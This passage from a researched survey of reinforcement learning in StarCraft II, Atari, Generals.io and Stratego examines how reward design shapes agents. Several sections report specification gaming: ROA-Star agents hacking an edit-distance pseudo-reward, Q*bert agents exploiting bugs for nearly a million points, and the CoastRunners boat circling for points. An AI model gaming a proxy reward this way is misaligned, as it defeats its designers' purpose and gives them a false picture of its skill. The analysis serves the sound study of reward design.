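The last column shows an alternative that DeepMind used for main exploiters and struggling main agents. It favours opponents about as strong as the agent, since an agent learns little from opponents it always loses to.

The weighting changes how much each improvement raises the agent's overall win rate in training. Winning 10 percentage points more often against the hardest opponent raises it by about 7 points under (1 − x)², but by only 3 if all opponents are equally likely. The same improvement against the easiest opponent adds about 0.1 points under (1 − x)². This pushes the agent to do well against its hardest opponent instead of on average, so it spends a lot of its training time facing attacks that are rare but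 effective.

In the simplified setup, the main agents reached 1,540 Elo when they were the only agents in the league. Adding main exploiters raised their rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The exploiters also made the league as a whole much harder to exploit. A measure that compares whole leagues when each plays its least exploitable mixture of agents rose from 6% to 35% with main exploiters, and to 62% once league exploiters were added.

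Cycles were also common in the full run. Across the league, Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3 million cycles of three players that included at least one exploiter, with each player beating the next in at least 70% of games. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The exploiters were specialists that beat some players and lost to others, while the main agents had to become good all-round players.

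### Results against human players

DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Blizzard's European ladder under anonymous accounts, against players who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The final agents had these results:

| Race | Rating | Wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 |

All three agents were at Grandmaster level and above 99.8% of ranked players, compared with 84% for the imitation agents. Reinforcement learning in the league produced this gain of about 2,350 rating points.

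The ladder gave an exact result for every game, but opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues say that the test does not directly measure how easily people could exploit the agent in repeated play. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Grandmaster players in the published recordings beat AlphaStar easily with unusual strategies, such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive turrets next to the enemy's base early in the game. The paper also reports that AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was doing.

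DeepMind's researchers had already trained agents to use the cannon rush, among other strategies, to test how robust the league was. But those agents were much weaker than a Grandmaster who chooses the rush because the opponent handles it badly.

### The January 2019 version

An earlier version of AlphaStar relied more openly on giving agents different rewards. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), says that each agent in the league had its own learning objective. One agent might have to beat a particular competitor, and another might have to beat a range of competitors while building more of a particular unit. These objectives changed during training. Irpan described this as giving each agent a slightly different reward function.

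An agent that gets a bonus for building a certain unit has a proxy in its reward, as OpenAI Five's heroes did. OpenAI rewarded gold and towers because they help a team win, whereas DeepMind rewarded particular units to get a varied set of opponents. A unit bonus can be useful even if it makes the agent that receives it worse, provided the other agents learn from playing against that agent.

This version played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, and saw all of the visible map at once instead of through a camera. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each, although TLO was not playing his usual race. A prototype that had to use a camera later lost a game to MaNa.

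DeepMind chose the agents for these matches from the league's Nash equilibrium, its least exploitable mixture of players. Irpan reports that the human faced a different agent in every game. This makes sense in a game with cycles, since an opponent who has learned to beat agent A may face agent B next. But it also makes the ten wins weak evidence of how any single agent would have performed against a professional who could study it.

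The final version replaced these individual objectives with the three league roles and the human strategies z. Its league exploiters supplied some of the variety that the unit bonuses had provided, while playing only for the game's result.

### What later agents found

Two teams at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's training with less computing power, and their results revealed more about what each part did. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play the Zerg race on a system that consumed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's rate. When they copied AlphaStar's league at this scale, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the same thing happened when they repeated the run several times.

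They got more variety by adding more human knowledge. They trained six further imitation agents, each on recordings that featured a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for new exploiters. They also wrote rules for a few critical situations. For example, if the enemy is preparing flying units, the agent should put up the building it needs to make anti-air units. Training pushed the agent towards the rule's choice only in those situations. After 57 days of training, the agent won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players.

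Han and colleagues also tested whether following human build orders conflicts with winning. They kept AlphaStar's 25% probability of applying the pseudo-rewards and, like AlphaStar, penalised departures from imitation, though only in the first four minutes of a match. The main agent still moved steadily away from human build orders. When they applied the pseudo-rewards all the time, the agent stayed close to human build orders but improved much more slowly and had low win rates against its own earlier versions and the built-in players. This test lasted only two days and also changed the choice of opponents, but it suggests that a stronger pseudo-reward would have interfered with the win signal.

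Work on the other Tencent agent, ROA-Star, revealed a fault in the pseudo-reward. Huang and colleagues write that agents could easily hack the edit distance on strategies they could not yet carry out. An agent would make the common military units on the list and skip the critical items.

Suppose the human built a Gateway, a Cybernetics Core, a Stargate, two Stalkers and a Void Ray. An agent that builds the Gateway, the Core and four Stalkers is two substitutions away from this list, so by edit distance it has followed two-thirds of the strategy. But it has built neither the Void Ray, the flying unit that was the point of the strategy, nor the Stargate needed to produce it.

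Huang and colleagues changed the reward so that the agent earned credit for each correct item only until its first mistake, and added a term that made the missed item more likely. In the example, the agent would get credit for two items, and the added term would make it more likely to build the Stargate. They compared the two methods on six strategies that the main agent followed poorly. Agents using AlphaStar's pseudo-reward never completed the last item in any of the six, while agents using the new method completed it in 50% to 80% of the games in which they got as far as that item.

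This is specification gaming inside a system whose main reward measured the goal exactly. It did limited harm in AlphaStar because the pseudo-reward was often switched off and an agent that followed a strategy badly could still win the match. The harm was a loss of variety, because the agent could collect the pseudo-reward without carrying out the strategies that most needed practice.

ROA-Star's exploiters used the new method to try strategies that the main agent had neglected. In AlphaStar's own league, the main exploiters did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in their copy of AlphaStar, but concluded that the exploiters had become too weak to find the main agents' remaining flaws.

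Their measurements support the second explanation, at least for the copy. After ten days of training, its main agent won 70.2% of games on average against players from both leagues, but only 1% against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star's main agent won 84.1% on average and 44% against its toughest opponent. The original AlphaStar trained for longer and with more computing power, so it may have been harder to exploit than the copy.

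ROA-Star also received a reward for scouting. A separate network estimated the opponent's strategy from what the agent had seen. Every 30 seconds, the agent earned reward if the estimate had improved but lost nothing if it had got worse. The same form of reward made the simulated bicycle go round in circles, and in principle an agent could earn extra reward by losing track of its opponent and finding it again. Huang and colleagues report no such behaviour. Agents with the scouting reward and access to the estimate found new enemy buildings sooner, and their win rate against one strategy based on Stalkers rose from 22% to 52%.

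Three professionals then played 20 games each against ROA-Star, with time to study its play between games. ROA-Star won 32 of the 60 games. It led all three players at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Even so, none of them found a plan that beat it every time.

### Did human data change the objective or only the search?

On one reading, human data only helped AlphaStar find good strategies. The match reward was for winning, which was exactly the designers' goal, and Vinyals and colleagues describe the human data as a way to help the agent explore and to keep strategies varied. The pseudo-rewards applied when the agent had a human strategy to follow, but in the games on Blizzard's ladder the agents had none and chose their own. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player who advised DeepMind, called AlphaStar's strategies and style entirely its own, which would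 be odd if training had simply held it to human play.

On the other reading, human data changed AlphaStar's objective. Its training minimised a weighted sum of several losses, only one of which came from winning and losing. The penalty for departing from the imitation network applied throughout training, whether or not the agent was given a strategy to follow. An agent that maximises reward minus such a penalty will not necessarily play the strategy that wins most often.

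A simplified example with a single choice shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the agent maximises its expected result minus c times the KL divergence of its choices from the imitation network's. The best probability for each strategy is then proportional to

q × exp(r / c)

where q is the imitation network's probability for the strategy and r is its expected result. Humans choose ground units 90% of the time and air units 10%. Ground units win 50% of games, so r = 0, and air units win 60%, so r = 0.2. Under a pure win reward, the agent should always choose air units. With c = 0.1, the best it can do under the combined objective is to choose them 45% of the time. With c = 0.01, it chooses them practically always.

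The effect on AlphaStar therefore depends on how strong the penalty was compared with the differences between strategies. Some evidence suggests that the penalty still mattered at the end of training. AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map and, outside the camera's view, aim more precisely than people can. An agent trained only to win would have used any such advantage it could find, but Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit these abilities, and attribute this to "the human prior". DeepMind also partly attributed the January version's modest number of actions per minute to imitation.

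Each reading is right about part of the training. Starting from the imitation network changed only the search for a good policy, because the starting point is not part of what training maximises. The penalty and the pseudo-rewards did change the objective, although DeepMind added them to improve the search. So AlphaStar's match reward was exactly the designers' goal, but its training objective as a whole was not.

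AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were both trained on more than winning, but in different ways. OpenAI Five earned reward for gold and towers whether or not they helped it win a particular game. AlphaStar's extra terms pulled it towards the way good players play, and those players were trying to win. That makes it fairly safe to stay close to human play, but doing so becomes a limit once the agent is better than the people it learned from. DeepMind's small-scale tests compared whole runs with and without the penalty for departing from human play. To find out whether the penalty was holding the final agents back, researchers would have to remove it late in a full-length run and see whether the agents won more often.

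## What do Atari agents that exploit bugs show about scores as objectives?

Atari agents learn from the on-screen score, which a program can read exactly. But an agent can often raise the score without getting any further in the game, and one agent found a bug in Q*bert worth almost a million points. The score was an exact reward if the researchers wanted a high score, and the agent did what they asked, even though the bug let it score outside the game's intended rules, but the score was only a proxy if they wanted the agent to play Q*bert as people do.

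### The score as a reward

An Atari agent's reward at each frame is the increase in score since the previous frame, as *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. Without discounting, the rewards for a whole game add up to the final score.

The games' designers wrote the scoring rules for human players. Someone who starts Kangaroo sees a mother kangaroo at the bottom of the screen and her joey at the top, and can guess what to do before scoring a point. An agent that starts from random play has only the pixels and the points. The designers also had little reason to worry about tedious ways of collecting points, since most people would get bored of them.

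### Reward clipping

DeepMind trained its Deep Q-Network (DQN) to maximise clipped rewards instead of the actual game score, counting every reward above 1 as 1 and every reward below −1 as −1. This practice, known as reward clipping, helped DQN learn 49 games with the same settings, although some games award single points and others thousands.

Clipping rewards keeps training updates to a manageable size. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that doubling the values a network must predict can quadruple the updates to its lower layers. When they trained on 57 games without clipping, the typical update size varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so any single step size was far too large for some games or far too small for others.

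But clipping can also reverse an agent's preferences. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, which it can sometimes eat. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. Suppose the agent only has time to eat either a 1,600-point ghost or five pellets.

| Choice | Points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| One ghost | 1,600 | 1 |
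| Five pellets | 125 | 5 |

The ghost is worth almost 13 times as many points as the pellets, but an agent with clipped rewards earns more reward by eating the pellets. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, because every reward is already between −1 and 1.

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art. It tracks the mean and spread of the values the network must predict, and trains the network on rescaled values. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, converted back to points, stay the same. The agent can then learn from the full score without enormous updates.

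With Pop-Art, the agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored higher. It did at least as well as the agent trained on clipped rewards in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player's score is 100%, the median difference was only 0.4 points, but the mean was 34 because scores were much higher in a few games.

In Time Pilot, however, learning from the full score led to a lower score. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved. The Pop-Art agent went straight for a mothership that is worth many points and opens the next level, but over a whole game the clipped agent's safer approach scored more. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to discounting. With γ = 0.99 and 15 decisions a second, a reward 12 seconds away keeps only about 16% of its value, so the agent gave little weight to the points its strategy would lose later.

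*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that clipping and discounting both give an agent a different objective from the one researchers use to evaluate it. The clipped objective still works well. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent trained on all 57 games reached a median of 110% of the human score with clipping and 101% without. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

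DQN therefore also succeeded with a training reward that did not exactly match the goal, even if the goal was only a high score. Later agents, including DeepMind's Agent57, learned from unclipped rewards and instead compressed the values they had to predict.

### Two exploits in Q*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained Atari agents with evolution strategies, a form of trial and error based on the results of whole games instead of single moves. They started from a network with random parameters. In each round they made 798 copies of the current network, added random noise to each, and had every copy play one game. They ranked the copies by score and averaged the best 50 to make the next network.

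Higher-ranked copies counted for more in the average. The best copy got about 8% of the weight and the fiftieth about 0.02%. Only rank mattered, so a copy that came first with a million points had no more influence than one that came first by ten points.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip the score, and they let each game run until the agent had lost all its lives or reached 25,000 steps. Their method therefore selected agents by their final score, which makes it a better test of the score as an objective than DQN was.

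In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing the colour of every cube. One trained agent collected some points and then stopped working on the level. Instead, it repeatedly let an enemy come close and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy jumped after it and died.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain this loop differently in the two versions of their paper. In the preprint, they write that the agent lost a life with each jump but earned enough points for the kill to gain an extra life. In the conference version, they describe a known bug in which the game, for some reason, doesn't count the jump as a lost life. Only the second explanation puts the program at fault, because under the first the game's rules were working as written.

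The other exploit certainly used a bug, which was previously unknown. The agent finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, and the agent quickly gained close to a million points without the game advancing to the second level. The same trick works on an original Atari console, so the fault is in the game, not in the software that emulates the console on a modern computer.

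Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on Q*bert and tested each in 30 games, which began with a varying number of idle moves.

| Training run | Average score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 263,242 | ±433,050 |
| 2 | 16,673 | ±6 |
| 3 | 5,137 | ±4,094 |

The network that had found the blinking platforms scored low in 22 of its 30 games, which implies that it used the bug in the other eight. This fits the average for run 1. If the network had scored 10,000 points in each of the 22 games, it would have needed about 960,000 in each of the other eight to reach that average.

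The average of 263,242 doesn't describe any game the network played. Each score was exact, but the average is a poor measure of how well the network plays Q*bert, because nearly all of it comes from eight games in which the bug occurred.

Agents trained on the unclipped score also strayed from the main task in games where they found no bug. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where enemies appear, to collect points for killing them. It could not tell when the invincibility ended. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that their agents pursued large rewards "sometimes even at the cost of the main game objective".

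### Montezuma's Revenge, Kangaroo and CoastRunners

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of chambers and collects keys and treasure. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, addressed this by recording one human game and starting the agent near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of the agent's attempts matched the human's score from that point on, they moved the starting point earlier, until the agent could play from the beginning.

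The recorded game scored 71,500, and the trained agent scored 74,500. The agent gained the difference by picking up more diamonds, but it also departed from the recording by using a key that reappeared after enough time had passed. Salimans and Chen call this "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". In the notes accompanying the code, OpenAI calls it "a flaw in the emulator". If the notes are right, a player on a real console could not have used the key this way.

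In Kangaroo, agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) explains that this earns more points in total than climbing to the joey. Reward clipping could make the problem worse. If the game awards the points for the rescue in a single step, an agent trained on clipped rewards gets no more for saving the joey than for one punch.

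The Kangaroo agents might also fail to climb because climbing is hard to learn. *HackAtari* (2024) describes the rescue as the more difficult goal and reports that agents learn to reach the joey in a variation without monkeys. That variation removes both the reward for punching and the danger of the climb, so it can't show which one kept the agents on the bottom floor.

CoastRunners is the best-known case of this kind, although it is not an Atari game. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

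In OpenAI's account, the points for these targets were part of the game's own scoring, and nobody added them to help the agent learn. DeepMind (2020) instead describes them as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based, which makes the case look like the bicycle that rode in circles.

### Bugs, loops and misplaced points

These cases fall into three groups, which differ in what a designer would have to repair.

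| What went wrong | Game | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Program bug | Q*bert | Made the platforms blink and pay out points |
| Program bug or scoring loop | Q*bert | Baited an enemy into jumping off the pyramid |
| Program bug or unknown feature | Montezuma's Revenge | Used a key that reappeared |
| Scoring loop | CoastRunners | Circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets |
| Score that does not track progress | Kangaroo | Punched monkeys instead of climbing |
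| Score that does not track progress | Alien | Waited for enemies where they appear |

A program bug contradicts the third claim in the clean-objective explanation, that the game is closed. The score can still be a good objective in the rest of the game, and a programmer can fix the bug without changing what the points are for. Agents have also exploited faulty physics in a hide-and-seek game with a clear winner, so this kind of exploit is not limited to scores.

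In a scoring loop, the program works as its makers wrote it, but it gives points for the same event any number of times. Go and chess have no such loops because each game gives a reward only once, when it ends. A designer could remove the loop in CoastRunners by letting each target give points only once, but the agent might then collect every target and still finish last.

The problem in Kangaroo would remain even if each monkey gave points only once, as long as the monkeys together were worth more points than rescuing the joey. The game rewards the wrong things, and a designer has to decide what the player should do and reward that. In the terms of the clean-objective explanation, the score is an inexact proxy for the rescue.

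### Did these agents fail?

On one view, calling the exploits failures means judging the agents by a goal that nobody gave them, because the researchers asked for a high score and got one. Salimans and Chen say that their method directly optimises "what we care about — the game score". OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) treats the agent's freedom to depart from the human demonstration as an advantage, because the agent can find solutions that the human had not considered. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the Q*bert bugs among their contributions.

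The games' instructions partly support this view. *OCAtari* (2023) describes the object of Kangaroo as scoring as many points as possible while rescuing the joey. An agent that only punches monkeys pursues the points but not the rescue. The documentation quoted in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* mentions only the mother's attempt to reach her joey, so by that description the same agent fails completely.

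People who compete to finish video games as fast as possible often exploit glitches too, and they aren't considered bad at the game for it. When someone finds a way to skip half a level, other players study it.

But the human comparison also supports the other side, because communities that keep such records often have separate categories for runs with and without glitches. They had to write these extra rules because ranking runs by time alone did not separate the kind of play they wanted to reward from other kinds. A human who uses a glitch also usually knows that it is one and could play without it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report no evidence that their Q*bert agent could complete the later levels.

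MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018) took the Q*bert exploits as a reminder that people may need to limit the strategies an AI can use. "Cheating" is a strong word for an agent that had no rule to break, but an exploit can still be a failure if it defeats the researchers' purpose. OpenAI, for example, had put CoastRunners in a benchmark meant to measure how well agents race, which can't be judged from a boat circling in a lagoon.

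The usual claim that an agent plays Atari at a human level compares its score with a person's, which is informative only if both got their points in roughly the same way. The Q*bert agent scored well by exploiting a bug, so its score did not demonstrate skill at the game.

An inexact score can still be a better objective than a learned reward function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained Atari agents on learned reward functions instead of the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learned function rewarded the agent for reaching the top of a ladder on the way to the key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely, much like the agent on the stepping stone in Van Roy's example. The game gives no points for standing on a ladder, so an agent trained on the score would have had no reason to stay there.

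### What MuZero adds

DeepMind's MuZero used the same algorithm whether its reward came from the result of the game, as in Go, chess and shogi, or from the score, as in Atari. Like AlphaZero, it combined a neural network with tree search, but it searched with a model of the game it had learned instead of relying on the rules. It played the board games at about AlphaZero's level and outscored earlier agents on the Atari benchmark as a whole.

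MuZero's success in Atari shows that this method does not depend on a win condition. The method did well on the measure it was trained on, whether that was winning or a score that a game company wrote to entertain people. If AlphaZero had succeeded mainly because winning is exactly what its designers wanted, we would expect the method to do much worse with Atari scores. This evidence suggests that good simulators and large amounts of practice, which both kinds of game offer, are more important.

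However, comparing MuZero's results in Go and Atari does not fully isolate the effect of the objective, because the games differ in other ways. In Go, the opponent improves along with the agent, whereas most Atari games present the same challenges every time. Atari games also give rewards throughout play, which makes credit assignment easier than in Go, where the only reward comes at the end. A high Atari score can also come from unintended play, so MuZero's results can show that agents can learn to raise scores, but not that scores are good measures of what designers want.

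A better test would keep the game and the algorithm the same and change only the reward. Van Hasselt and colleagues came close when they replaced reward clipping with Pop-Art. The agent clearly played differently under the new objective, but its score rose in Ms. Pac-Man, fell in Time Pilot and barely changed in the median game.

### Shortcuts under an exact reward

An agent can also earn reward by playing the game as intended without having learned what its designers think it has. Pong is a good example because its reward has none of the problems of Kangaroo or Q*bert. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the agent gets +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one.

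The opponent's paddle in Pong follows a fixed rule, moving up or down toward the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that rely on the paddle in this way. Maps showing which parts of the screen influence such an agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be simply watching the ball.

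Researchers can expose the shortcut by changing the game. Blüml and colleagues built a version of Pong in which the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should not make the game harder for a player who watches the ball, but the agents' performance drops. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) also reports that agents rely on the opponent's paddle. Agents don't need the shortcut, since *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that an agent can play Pong without seeing the opponent at all.

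Blüml and colleagues made more than 224 such variations across 33 games by altering the console's memory while a game was running. Most make the game easier. In Freeway, for example, the player has to get a chicken across a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still.

They then compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games. The people practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 more, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. Their scores rose on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, but most of their scores fell severely on the variations. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels, lost more than half its score on 10 of the games. Its average across a wider set of variations stayed above human level.

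Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. Some of the failures probably have a simpler explanation, since several variations only change colours, and a network can fail on any unfamiliar picture, whatever strategy it has learned. But unfamiliar pictures can't explain all the failures. The team also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops.

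The shortcut in Pong resembles KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack. In both cases the reward matched the goal exactly, but training almost never included the situations that would have exposed what the program had failed to learn. The shortcut is not specification gaming, because the agent won its points by returning the ball. The agent needed opponents whose paddle positions did not reveal where the ball was, and a better objective would not have helped.

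In Kangaroo, by contrast, researchers have gone back to writing rewards by hand. The software library *JAXtari* (2026) includes a version of the game that penalises the player for punching monkeys. *Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* (2026) trains separate skills for the game, with a reward of 20 for reaching certain positions in the climb and 1 for scoring by punching an enemy. People who knew the game chose these numbers, as with OpenAI Five's reward table, and the numbers carry the same kind of risk. If the agent could collect the 20 again by stepping away from a position and back, the new reward would have created another scoring loop.

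## Can large real-time games be won from the win signal alone?

In 2026 a program trained only on wins and losses, without human games or a league of opponents, became the strongest player of Generals.io, an online real-time strategy game. In a game of that size, then, shaped rewards and imitation save computation, but a designer with enough computing power can do without them. The question remains open for Dota 2 and StarCraft II, which are far larger. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both relied on more than the win signal in those games.

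### A small real-time strategy game

In Generals.io, each player starts with a base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and wins by capturing the other player's general. On each half-second turn, a player can move units from one cell to a neighbouring one. The general produces a unit every other turn, and each ordinary cell a player owns gains one every 50 turns. Players see only their own cells and the ones next to them, plus a scoreboard of both sides' total land and army.

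*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid) describes an agent that received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. A game that reached 2,048 turns ended with a reward of 0 for both sides. The latest version of the network always played both sides. Training took seven days on four GPUs. The published settings imply about 40 billion turns, or some 55 million games at the average self-play length of 730 turns.

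The agent handled credit assignment with a value function, as AlphaZero and AlphaStar did. The advantage of an action measures how much better the game went after it than the network had predicted. In many positions the game is already decided and the advantage is close to zero, so Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained only on the quarter of turns with advantages furthest from zero. This halved the time for each round of training. In 24-hour comparisons, runs that discarded some turns this way finished 150 to 250 Elo points above runs that used every turn.

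They also played matches with a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds, rather than with the latest network. Once training was well under way, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one by a mean of 65 Elo points. Their intuition is that averaging preserves skills against opponents the latest network no longer plays. Preserving such skills was also one of the purposes of AlphaStar's league.

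The training objective contained one term besides the result, an entropy bonus that encourages the agent to vary its choices, so strictly speaking this agent was not trained on winning alone either. But the bonus contains no knowledge of the game, and its weight fell from 0.05 to about 0.006 during training.

### Results on the public ladder

The agent played on the game's public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026 and ranked first in all ten weekly standings covering that period. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. By 20 September it had beaten Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, by 32 to 18. The result against shimatetsu is weaker evidence, because an evenly matched player would do at least that well in 50 games about 3% of the time.

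Straka, Lisý and Schmid also used several methods to recalculate everyone's rating from the 173,776 ranked games played in those two months. The agent came first by every method. Its lead was least certain under the version of Elo that counts only about the last ten games, for which they estimated a 25% chance that another player was at least as strong.

Mithraaaa had 256 games to look for a weakness in a fixed network, and still lost almost three-quarters of them. AlphaStar's ladder opponents had less repeated play than this. But the games were a much less thorough search than the trained attacks on KataGo, so the agent may well have weaknesses that nobody has found.

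### Starting the players closer together

Training with the win signal alone did not work when it started on full-sized maps. The two generals are at least 17 steps apart, so an agent that moves at random hardly ever captures one. An army that picks one of four directions at random has a 1 in 64 chance of taking three particular steps in a row, but about a 1 in 17 billion chance of taking 17. The real odds of a capture are better because an army can take many routes and has hundreds of turns to try them, but they were still too low for training to get going.

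Straka, Lisý and Schmid therefore used a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks. At first they placed the generals 2–6 steps apart, where even random play often ends in a capture. The distance then grew to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 steps. The agent moved on when it won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. This threshold is low, but the curriculum only had to train the agent until its games against itself produced winners. Salimans and Chen used the same idea in Montezuma's Revenge, starting their agent near the end of a recorded game.

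A curriculum can replace shaping as a way to get learning started, and unlike the kind of shaping OpenAI used, it can't reward an agent for losing. OpenAI Five could in principle collect more reward in a game it lost than its winning opponent did. This couldn't happen with the Generals.io agent, because its reward was the same at every stage of the curriculum and the last stage was the full game. A badly chosen curriculum can still waste time or teach habits that the agent has to unlearn.

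The curriculum still required knowledge of the game. The designers had to recognise that the first wins were so rare because of distance, and they needed a simulator that let them put the generals where they liked. Although the agent learned what to do from wins and losses, the designers also chose what it would remember. Its inputs include the castles it has seen, the last enemy army it saw on each cell and how long ago that was, the current point in the 50-turn production cycle, and a record of the opponent's total land and army over the last 512 turns.

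### How much shaping helped

A year earlier, two of the same researchers, Straka and Schmid (2025), had reported in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* that shaping was very useful in this game. They trained an agent for 36 hours on one GPU. It first imitated 16,320 human games and then played against recent versions of itself, with added rewards for having more land, troops and castles than the enemy. It reached the top 25 on the ladder.

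Without shaped rewards, Straka and Schmid's agent soon settled on gathering an army and attacking, a strategy experienced players could fend off. The agent trained with shaped rewards won 71.9% of its games against the one trained without them. Straka and Schmid said they used shaping because the games were long and their computing power was limited.

Their added rewards were potential-based, which leaves the best policies unchanged, so aggression was no better a strategy for the unshaped agent than for the shaped one. The unshaped agent had found a way of playing that beat its training opponents and had not yet found anything better. The theorem that guarantees the best policies stay the same doesn't predict which policies an agent will find in 36 hours.

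For the 2026 agent, Straka, Lisý and Schmid tested shaping directly. They trained four agents on the win signal alone and four with potential-based shaping, on one GPU each. All eight used the starting-distance curriculum and a slightly smaller board. The potential was

Φ = 0.3 × log(a/a′) / log 1.6 + 0.3 × log(l/l′) / log 1.3

where a and l are the agent's army and land, a′ and l′ are the enemy's, and each fraction is limited to between −1 and 1. A player with 20% more of both has a potential of about 0.32. The agent receives that amount as it builds the lead, loses it if the lead disappears, and gives back whatever remains when the game ends. Its rewards over the whole game therefore still add up to +1 or −1. OpenAI Five's heroes, by contrast, kept their reward for gold whatever happened later.

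Shaping hurt slightly at the very beginning, but after 24 hours the shaped agents led by about 150 Elo points on average and won 75% of head-to-head games. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to about 90 points, and they won 65%.

The researchers had paired the runs by random seed, and this average combines four differences within pairs, which after 48 hours were +2, −1, +152 and +219. Two of the win-only agents had caught up completely, and the other two were still far behind. Four pairs are too few to show how often a win-only agent catches up or how long it takes. Straka, Lisý and Schmid suspect that the gap would narrow further with more training, but they did not train a shaped agent at the scale of their final agent, which played about 15 times as many turns as the agents in these runs.

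The 2025 result is consistent with this. A 71.9% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 163 Elo points, close to the shaped agents' lead after 24 hours. The two projects differed in their networks and use of human games, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But both found that shaping helped agents a lot when they trained for about a day on one GPU, while the champion trained without it for 28 GPU-days.

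### Stratego

Stratego is a turn-based board game, but like real-time strategy games it is long and hides much of the position from each player. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until the piece attacks or is attacked. DeepMind (2022) notes that tree search, which AlphaZero relied on, does not scale well enough for this game.

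In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained DeepNash starting from random play, without search, human games or rewards for capturing pieces. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, and placed third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings.

DeepNash's reward was not purely the result of the game, however. Whenever it chose an action a, the training procedure subtracted

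η × log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

from its reward and added the same amount to its opponent's. Here π(a) is the probability the agent now gives the action, π_ref(a) is the probability a fixed reference policy gives it, and η is 0.2. If the reference policy chose a move 30% of the time and the agent now chooses it 60% of the time, the move costs the agent about 0.14. This keeps two copies of the agent from endlessly chasing each other's latest strategy. Once training had settled, Perolat and colleagues made the current policy the new reference and repeated the process.

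AlphaStar's training had a similar penalty, but its reference was a fixed imitation of human players. DeepNash's reference is its own earlier policy, which improves along with it. As the two policies converge, the penalty shrinks towards zero and only the game's reward remains. An idealised version of the method provably ends at a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

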